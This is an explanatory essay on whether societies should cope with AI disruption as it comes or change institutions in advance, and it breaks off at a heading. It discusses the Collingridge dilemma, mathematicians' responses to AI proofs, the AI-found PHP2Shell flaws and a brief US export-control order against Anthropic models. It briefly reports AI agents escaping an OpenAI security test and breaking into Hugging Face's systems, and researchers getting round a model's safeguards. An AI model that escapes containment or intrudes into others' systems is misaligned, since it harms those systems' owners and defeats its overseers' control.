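# Should societies manage AI disruption as an emergency or change their institutions in advance?

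## What is the difference between coping with a disruption and changing the rules?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can now disrupt a profession, a market or a public service within weeks, while legislatures and agencies usually take years to change the rules. People who study technology and government give two broad answers. Some argue that societies can only deal with each disruption as it comes, and should look for the least bad way through. Others argue that norms and rules have to be in place before the harm occurs. Scholars had much the same disagreement about nuclear power and air pollution in the 1970s.

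In December 2026 AI does a large and growing share of mental work as well as skilled people do, or better. It is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he has a commercial interest in the technology, but people without one report similar things. The economist Dani Rodrik (2026), in *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, had long told himself that judgment and imagination would stay human. Then he asked a chatbot to advise the White House on an imagined shortage of home care workers. It produced a costed memo covering federal grants, pay rates and a visa for caregivers, and added a political strategy he had not asked for. Rodrik also finds AI in legal briefs, software code, customer service and student essays, and regards its use by students as unstoppable.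 Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds accounting, translation and advertising to the fields that AI is reshaping.

### Acute and creeping disruption

An acute disruption is a sudden, visible break in how a profession, market or public service works that calls for action within days or weeks. A creeping disruption is a harm that builds slowly, with no single moment that forces anyone to respond.

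Crisis researchers Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, draw a similar distinction between "fast-burning" crises, which have a clear beginning and end (the Cuban missile crisis is the textbook case), and creeping crises, which have neither. They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or the systems that keep people alive. It develops over time and across places, smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities never fully deal with it. Their examples include antibiotic resistance and the accumulation of personal data by companies and governments.

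Real cases mix sudden and gradual disruption. Boin and colleagues use a typology from earlier work that separates how fast a crisis starts from how fast it ends, so a crisis can start suddenly and last for years. In software security, flaws accumulate unnoticed in old code for decades, and then a new AI model finds thousands of them in a few weeks.

Creeping crises are hard to manage mostly because they attract too little attention. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the death of the film star Rock Hudson in 1985 led the Reagan administration to begin treating it as a full-blown health crisis. Slow onset gives the authorities time to act, but only if they realise that they need to. Boin and colleagues also warn that when officials deal well with a symptom, attention can fade while the underlying threat keeps growing. If that is right, good emergency management can sometimes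 delay the lasting remedy. They argue this from concepts and illustrations and do not measure how often it happens, so their argument justifies looking for the effect in particular cases but not yet expecting it everywhere.

### Before or after, temporary or lasting

An ad hoc response is a measure that the people affected or the people in charge improvise for one event, without a standing procedure. A standing rule is a law, norm or procedure that applies to all future cases of a kind until someone changes it. Institutional change is a lasting change in who may decide, by what rules, and with what money and staff. For example, a statute that requires companies to test their AI models is a standing rule. Setting up an inspectorate with a budget, engineers and the power to stop a release is institutional change, and the statute may have little effect without something like it.

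Measures for dealing with a disruption differ in timing and in duration. They can come before or after the harm, and they can lapse when the episode ends or stay in place. These two distinctions are separate, so coping can begin before the harm and rules can change after it. The table combines the distinctions, using the example of AI that finds software flaws faster than people can fix them.

| | Temporary measure | Lasting measure |
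|---|---|---|
| Before the harm | A developer withholds a model that is good at finding flaws until defenders have had time to use it | A law obliges every developer to test new models for hacking ability before release |
| After the harm | Attackers exploit a flaw, and the software's maker rushes out an emergency patch | A legislature passes a security law in response to a serious attack |

The temporary restriction before release is a real example from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. This frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Under the plan in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave eleven partner organisations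 and more than 40 others access so that they could repair their own software. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the aim was to let software makers test the model against their own defences first.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A restriction before release therefore gives people time to repair flaws, but they still have to do the repairs.

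It also binds only the company that adopts it. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and thought those developers might release them without safeguards. But a company can impose or lift such a measure very quickly. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. Amodei said he was ready to extend the delay if progress by January does not satisfy him, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

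It can quickly become hard to tell a temporary measure from a lasting one. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a programme with three tiers of access for security professionals, which covers future models as well as current ones. An exception made for one model in April had become close to a standing procedure within six months, though Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes.

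An emergency patch permanently changes the software, but it still counts as a temporary response here because it doesn't oblige anyone to address the next flaw. A patch comes after the harm only if attackers have already used the flaw. The OpenBSD maintainers, for example, acted early when they fixed a bug that Mythos Preview had found for them.

There are proposals for a permanent testing duty, and partial versions of one. Testing and auditing is one of the five principles in Amodei's outline for US legislation. President Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The order provides for a government review of powerful models before release, which the signed text cut to 30 days from the 90 in an earlier draft. AGORA's summary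 of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), also lists classified benchmarks for AI models. But such rules last only until somebody changes them. Trump had scrapped an earlier review 17 months before, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* points out.

Laws have followed disasters in other fields too. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London foreign-affairs think tank Chatham House, cites the nuclear safety norms that followed the Chernobyl accident and the bank capital requirements that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Experts had understood both risks long before. Such a law comes too late for the disaster that prompted it but is in place before the next one, so the contrast between reacting and preparing is less sharp than it seems.

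Some emergency responses follow procedures prepared in advance, and only those that don't are ad hoc. Boin and Lodge observed in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* (2019) that almost every public bureaucracy now has a crisis room and a trained crisis communications team. A fire brigade is a permanent institution for dealing with emergencies. So a society that prefers to cope with disruptions as they come may still need lasting institutions to do so well.

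### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* gives the best-known explanation of why it is hard to decide when to intervene in a technology. A technology is easy to steer early on, but its effects are still unknown. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes him as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. *The Collingridge Dilemma* (Morozov, 2012) describes this as a trade-off between knowing what a technology does and being able to influence where it goes.

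Steering gets harder for a fairly mundane reason. People and firms adjust to the technology, invest in it, and acquire an interest in keeping it. Collingridge called the result entrenchment; a more common word is lock-in, the state in which investments, habits and interests have made a technology or a rule costly to change. (Rules can lock in too, which matters for anyone who wants to write them early.)

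The difficulty of knowing a technology's effects early on seems to favor waiting and responding to harms as they appear, while the loss of control over time seems to favor acting at once. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach argued for acting early through "upstream" governance, meaning control over how developers build and introduce a technology. He reasoned that regulation works worse once the technology has taken root or something major has gone wrong. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him and remarks that he is more or less restating Collingridge. The remark is fair, and it points to a gap in the argument, since a regulator can have good reasons to want early control without knowing early enough what to control.

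Collingridge himself drew neither conclusion. Genus and Stirling show in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers frequently cite the dilemma but mostly pass over his proposed response. He wanted societies to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of applying a remedy if a decision turns out to be mistaken. They could keep this cost low by, for instance, relying on many small units instead of a few huge ones and keeping alternatives available. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle. He advised against decisions that could not be taken in small steps.

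This approach is appealing for AI but has clear problems. A company can end a six-week delay whenever it chooses, so that decision is easy to reverse. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is almost impossible to reverse, because copies spread cheaply, as Makrehchi notes, and nobody can recall them. Makrehchi also finds that AI production stays concentrated because of economies of scale, and such an industry shows several of Collingridge's warning signs. Flexibility would mean giving up some of those economies, a loss Collingridge accepted. Genus and Stirling also object on political grounds that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get any real influence over the decisions.

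The dilemma is less binding in practice than its starkest version suggests, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. The article finds that control has worked best in three situations: where a new technology does damage in a familiar way, as with most pollution; where engineers and operators have built caution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation; and where the risks come from the research itself rather than from later use. Control has gone badly where the causal mechanism is new, where the harm depends on how people and politics respond, or where the technology is a diffuse set of capabilities that nobody can define well.

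AI probably falls on both sides of this divide. Security engineers have understood software flaws for decades, and AI changes the speed and cost of finding them, so a requirement to test AI for hacking ability would rest on existing knowledge. Its effects on employment or public trust look much more like the hard cases. Catching up later also works only if the damage can be reversed. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, and the article counts this as a success only on the assumption that the environment could withstand the delay.

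### The two positions

Those who favour coping argue that nobody can reliably foresee which harms AI will bring, or get binding rules agreed before those harms arrive, so rules written early will often target the wrong problems. They would focus on responding quickly and on resilience, the capacity to absorb whatever shock comes and recover from it. In each case they would choose the feasible option with the fewest serious objections, knowing that it will not solve the problem.

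Those who favour changing institutions in advance argue that by the time a harm is obvious, people already use the technology, have invested in it and have formed habits around it, and some of the damage cannot be repaired. They would therefore set norms, tests and powers beforehand and revise them with experience, accepting that the first version will be partly wrong.

Few writers hold either view in its pure form. Rodrik is close to the pure case for changing the rules. He thinks governments must regulate AI, "better sooner than later", and compares this restraint to the rules on performance-enhancing drugs. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) are also close to that view in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, which starts from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a security test at OpenAI and broke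 into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chatham House accepts the strongest premise for coping, that binding international rules may become possible only after a crisis, but argues that the quality of those rules will depend heavily on work done beforehand. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want both more resilience and serious institutional reform. They also expect the pace of social transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. If they are right, there is more time for reform than the advances in AI alone would suggest.

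Makrehchi surveys earlier upheavals and finds that societies eventually learned to govern them through new norms and institutions, although this took decades with the printing press. He proposes a test for whether AI will follow the same pattern. It probably will if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but a break with the past becomes more likely if AI overwhelms them within months.

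## How do professions and industries cope when AI disrupts them suddenly?

Professions can change their habits faster than a legislature can change the law, because their members need only agree among themselves. In 2026, AI disrupted both mathematics and software maintenance within a few months. AI companies solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and maintainers of widely used software had to deal with a surge of newly found security flaws.

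### Mathematics

At first mathematicians dealt with AI case by case. In one dispute, a company's AI program called Gauss finished a computer-checked proof that a group of mostly early-career mathematicians had spent almost two years preparing. The group had been open to working with AI, but not to a company using its computing power to get a splashy result from their project. Matt Ballard called this "drive-by proving". Experienced users of Lean, the proof-checking software, helped the group respond, partly because they worried about how the company's press release would describe the earlier work. This ad hoc response depended on volunteers having the time and standing to help.

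A more lasting response was already under way at a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. Sixteen researchers from 15 universities spent several months drafting a common statement and agreed on the main points, according to Leiden University (2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June, starts from customs that mathematicians already had: specific people take credit for a result and answer for its correctness, and in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow an argument. The drafters also want mathematicians to clearly disclose their use of AI, as the Lorentz Center reports, and to remain responsible for what they publish.

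The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians from all countries, endorsed the declaration. Ilka Agricola, who chairs its publishing committee, sees great possibilities in AI as an honest research assistant, but in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* she calls most of what is going on "a total mess where science itself is under attack". Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reported that more than 2,100 mathematicians had signed the declaration, but that the work of getting its principles respected still lay ahead.

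Some of that work has gone well. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, which is quick for a profession. We can't credit the declaration with all of this, because teachers were giving similar advice before it came out. In May, the MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof told students in a guide for beginners to keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI (Etingof, 2026). We also don't know how many authors use AI without disclosing it.

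The signatories' rule on credit, which reserves authorship for humans, has had less success. Quanta Magazine found that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The International Mathematical Union has no power to stop either company.

Even full compliance might not protect credit for human work. In *The Leiden Declaration*, a commentary on the text, Bachman points out that mathematicians normally cite only the work they use directly. If an AI result relies on a human theorem, a paper that uses the result will cite it but may never mention the theorem. If AI proofs come to outnumber human ones, as Bachman expects, human work will move further down the chain of citations. Mathematicians could fix this by changing how they cite, though tracing every result back to its origins would be a lot of work.

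On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, criticised AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, a public test of how good a model is. They think this harms mathematics because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The proxy used to work well enough because someone who proved a hard theorem had usually learned something they could teach to others. Now a company can publish a correct AI proof before anyone has learned much from it.

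Some mathematicians who share the worry also use AI enthusiastically. The day before the medallists' statement, Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, described using AI to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams. He finds the debate over whether AI is good or bad beside the point, and asks how mathematicians will protect what matters "before it gets irreversibly destroyed". According to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Terence Tao, one of the medallists, has called for rethinking the entire field and insists that mathematicians need not passively accept changes from outside.

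People without permanent jobs have the most to lose. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

That is a striking share for so short a period, but the survey measured what people expected, and nobody yet knows how many will leave. It reached only about five people per institution on average, and those most worried about AI may have been more inclined to answer. But almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the survey may well understate how they felt by the end of that month. Tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, lists an exodus of early-career mathematicians within five years among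 the concerns about AI. The survey is consistent with that concern but can't confirm it.

The October release came less than four weeks after the medallists' declaration, so the declaration did not noticeably restrain OpenAI. Established mathematicians are affected too, mostly by losing time. Tasmin complains of people who post AI-generated counterexamples on social media with no intention of writing them up, and leave the profession to deal with them. An established professor can handle some extra checking, but a postdoc whose next application depends on an unsolved problem may lose a career, and rules about disclosure or credit don't create new posts. Whether the public should support people in that position is a question about social insurance.

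### The PHP emergency

PHP is a free programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let outsiders run their own code on a web server. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds much of the work, published a candid account the same day, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

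In 2024, a developer repairing something else noticed the first signs of one of the flaws, but nobody could then show that an attacker could use it. The security team drafted several repairs, and Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that each had a drawback: one would have broken existing software, another risked giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes on the makers of thousands of add-ons. Because the team needed everyone's agreement and feared releasing a bad repair, it repeatedly dropped and resumed the work for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

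The team knew the code better than anyone, but there was a serious objection to every option it had. Advocates of coping expect societies to face such choices all the time. The team had no procedure for picking the least bad option, and it had no deadline because there was no evidence of an attack.

AI supplied the evidence. On 30 July, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The repair then became the Foundation's top priority, and after two years of delay the developers released a fix in about ten weeks.

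They could move that fast partly because the PHP Foundation already had a standing security team. It had announced the team in May, five months before the emergency, with money from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, and added staff in July and September. The Foundation says that without this funding, several people could not have worked on the problem full time, and eventually around the clock. This institutional change helped make the emergency response possible, even though nobody had designed it with these two flaws in mind.

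During those ten weeks everyone involved relied on coordinated disclosure, an established custom in software security. The finders of a flaw tell the maintainers privately, and the maintainers share the repair with a few large distributors and hosting companies. All of them keep it secret until the public can install it. The arrangement depends on trust, and here it gave way in the last two days:

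- On the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, with an exaggerated severity score. The Foundation moved the release forward from 22 to 21 October, but could not go at once because distributors were still packaging the fix.
- That evening Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.
- Early on 21 October the security company Chainguard released software containing the fix ahead of everyone else, according to the Foundation, so that attackers could study the repair while other users waited. Chainguard did not respond to questions about this from Greig (2026), who covered the dispute in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

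Governments and companies protected themselves by taking services offline or limiting access to them. In Britain, 32 government services were offline and four more were partly unavailable on 22 October, mainly as a precaution, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026), citing Sky News. France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, and Finland's state IT provider took government services offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Wikimedia finished its emergency maintenance by 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026), and several British public bodies were back online that afternoon.

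These organisations did not need permission because they were closing their own sites. Some also had help from a standing agency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had worked with security companies before the public announcement so that they could prepare protection for their customers. It then advised anyone who could neither update nor apply a temporary defence soon enough to consider going offline.

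Much of the burden fell on people who had no part in the delay. Website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages for users, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). The project has one full-time employee, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, and otherwise depends on contractors and volunteers. A week before the emergency, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) asked the businesses that rely on PHP to help pay for its security.

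Many sites will stay exposed. The developers patched only the versions they still support, and Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. A separate count found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them running versions that no longer receive updates, but it doesn't establish that every one of these systems is open to attack.

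Irei asked in December whether all this was an overreaction, and the evidence is mixed. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes came out, and during the emergency Sky News cited its cloud division as saying that attackers were exploiting them widely. But SC Media UK found in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October, although attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, nobody had reported mass break-ins. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the secrecy, which largely held, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The threat was real, but we can't tell from a quiet week afterwards how much of the calm was due to the precautions.

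Whittaker judges the disclosure process more kindly than Krazit (2026), who writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that it was a model in some ways but broke down at the critical moment. Krazit was writing on the day of the release and Whittaker nine days later, when the feared attacks had not come. Both views are consistent with a secret that was kept for about ten weeks and got out just before the end.

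The measures taken in the PHP case differed a good deal in how long they lasted.

| Measure | Who took it | What gave them the power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy until release | Finders, maintainers and distributors | A voluntary promise | Ended with the release, after leaks |
| Taking sites offline | Site owners and governments | Control of their own sites | Several sites returned within about a day |
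| Majority decisions in place of consensus | PHP's security team | Control of its own procedures | Meant to last; the team is still working out the details |
| Dedicated security team | The PHP Foundation | Its own budget | In place since May, but dependent on outside money |

The change in how the team makes decisions may matter most, because it addresses the cause of the two-year delay. The Foundation also argues that its leaders would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose fix is held up by hard trade-offs. Neither claim has had a real test yet. Within a week of the emergency release, researchers revealed another major PHP bug. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that it was not getting an emergency patch. The small team may have sensibly judged the bug less urgent, or it may have been running out of capacity.

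### More flaws than anyone can fix

PHP was part of a much broader rise in reported flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A company that size can pay engineers to keep up, but most small open-source teams can't. PHP's security team, for example, published 15 confirmed flaws between July and October, but also had to read over 100 reports that were mistaken, repeated an earlier one or described something nobody could reproduce.

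The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger for Project Glasswing and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). That puts the share fixed at roughly 4%. The true share could be higher if maintainers have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and they have had little time to fix the most recently reported ones. Still, the bottleneck Anthropic described in June remained in November. Flaws have become easy to find, but most of the remaining work falls on people Anthropic does not employ.

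*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled. Defenders can't reliably tell in advance which flaws will matter, so they hurry to patch a great many.

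Hurried patching can itself cause damage. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI. Still, the failure at an agency with plenty of expertise suggests that rushed patches can cause outages elsewhere too, including at small hospitals and town councils, which have far fewer people to test a patch before installing it.

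### A community that closed

Some groups do not adapt at all. For years, volunteers painstakingly rebuilt the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. By October 2026, AI could do much of this work. The task suits AI agents well because a computer can automatically check the result against the original game (TechSpot, *Decompilation on Steroids*, 2026). On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing, and its organisers said AI had broken the community side of the work (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, 2026).

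The hobbyists and the mathematicians shared one problem, because the value of their work lay partly in doing it together and learning from it. But mathematicians also have journals, degrees, salaried posts and an international union, which give them places to adopt a new rule and reasons to follow it. A hobby site has little beyond its members' enthusiasm. It can also close without much harm to outsiders, which PHP's maintainers could never do. Closing may even have been a reasonable choice for its members, though it left newcomers with one fewer place to learn the craft.

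### Do the people affected know best?

There is a good argument for leaving these decisions to the people affected. Only developers who knew PHP well could tell which repair would break which software. A regulator who had ordered a quick fix in 2024 might well have got a bad one. Outsiders would probably also have missed the medallists' distinction between a correct proof and one that people understand.

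But the PHP team had most of the relevant knowledge for two years and didn't act on it. It lacked a demonstrated attack, enough staff and a way to settle disagreements. People with relevant knowledge also have a stake in the outcome. Mathematicians gain if credit stays with humans, and the PHP Foundation blames a lack of resources in the same statement that asks for money. The Foundation may still be right, as Whittaker also finds open-source software massively underfunded. Members of an affected group also rarely all agree or face equal risk. Fields Medal winners can speak for mathematics with great authority, but they don't face the same risk as the graduate students in the MIT survey.

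The larger difficulty is that neither profession controls the cause of its disruption. AI companies decide when to publish proofs and who may use their strongest models, and governments can intervene, as the US government did in June 2026. The owners of old websites decide whether to update them. Each affected group changed what it controlled, such as its own papers, voting procedure or website, and could do little more than appeal to everyone else.

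OpenAI's conduct suggests that a custom agreed beforehand can extend that reach. When it found the PHP flaw in August, it told the maintainers privately, and the flaw stayed secret for weeks. In October it released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Software security already had a well-known custom for announcing discoveries that affect other people's work, but mathematics had none for AI companies to follow.

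The custom is probably only part of the explanation. A company that published a dangerous flaw without warning would face outrage and perhaps lawsuits, while one that publishes a famous proof mostly gets praise. If mathematicians want a similar custom, they will need to give companies a reason to follow it. They could offer or withhold their help in explaining AI proofs, since a result that nobody understands is of limited use to the field.

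## What happened when the US government improvised in June 2026?

Unlike mathematicians and PHP's maintainers, a government can order an AI company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreign nationals quickly enough, so it cut off all users. The department had no standing procedure for such a case and stretched export law to cover it. It withdrew the order 18 days later.

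### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. The Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld was also told that the government had approved the release, but her source was one unnamed person close to Anthropic.

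The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

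Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. Its older models kept working, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that even a company with only American staff could lose a service if it had built Fable 5 into its products.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick gave a more general reason in the letter itself, according to Freifeld's report, which was based on a copy that Reuters saw. He warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Bloomberg's reporters also saw a copy and wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts are compatible if the letter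 named a legally recognised risk without giving facts to show that these models posed it. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint that it had received only verbal evidence.

### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two authorities Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter.

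Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, mostly to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. But it had never used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

Mayer Brown's lawyers found several other ways the order was new. Commerce treated the AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told industry in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's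 authority. But Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the worry about foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do.

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem. They also asked what would have to happen for the restrictions to end, and who would decide.

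### The terms of return

Access returned in two stages. In the first, on 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

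On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter, seen by Reuters, saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and doesn't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also doesn't bind other developers.

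According to Anthropic's account of the settlement, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

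### Bailey's criticism

Two weeks after the controls ended, Bailey (2026) called the episode "vibe policymaking" in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that the United States can't reliably measure how dangerous a frontier model is, hasn't settled how officials should respond to the danger, and lacks an institution designed for either task. Officials had still not published what triggered the order or why they lifted it. Less capable models that had been public since October 2025 had the same weakness, so in his view the government could not tell a new danger from an old one in a more powerful product.

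If weaker models could do the same things as Fable 5, withdrawing it protected hardly anyone. Most of the evidence that they could comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. The company said that all eight other models it tried could produce the most serious result in Amazon's report. The experts' open letter supported Anthropic, and the government published nothing to contradict it. The claim is probably right, but outsiders can't check whether officials knew of something worse.

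Government testimony supports Bailey's complaint about process. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said they did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

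That answer complicates the claim that no competent institution existed. CAISI had enough expertise to judge the safeguards, and the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 before its release. Yet Commerce shut off the model three days after launch. The problem may have been the lack of a procedure connecting the people who test models with the people who sign orders, more than a shortage of experts. Bailey partly allows for this by calling for a stronger, better-funded CAISI with direct links to the security agencies. He also wants structured access to models before release and published standards that tie each level of severity to a set response.

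### What the government could say in reply
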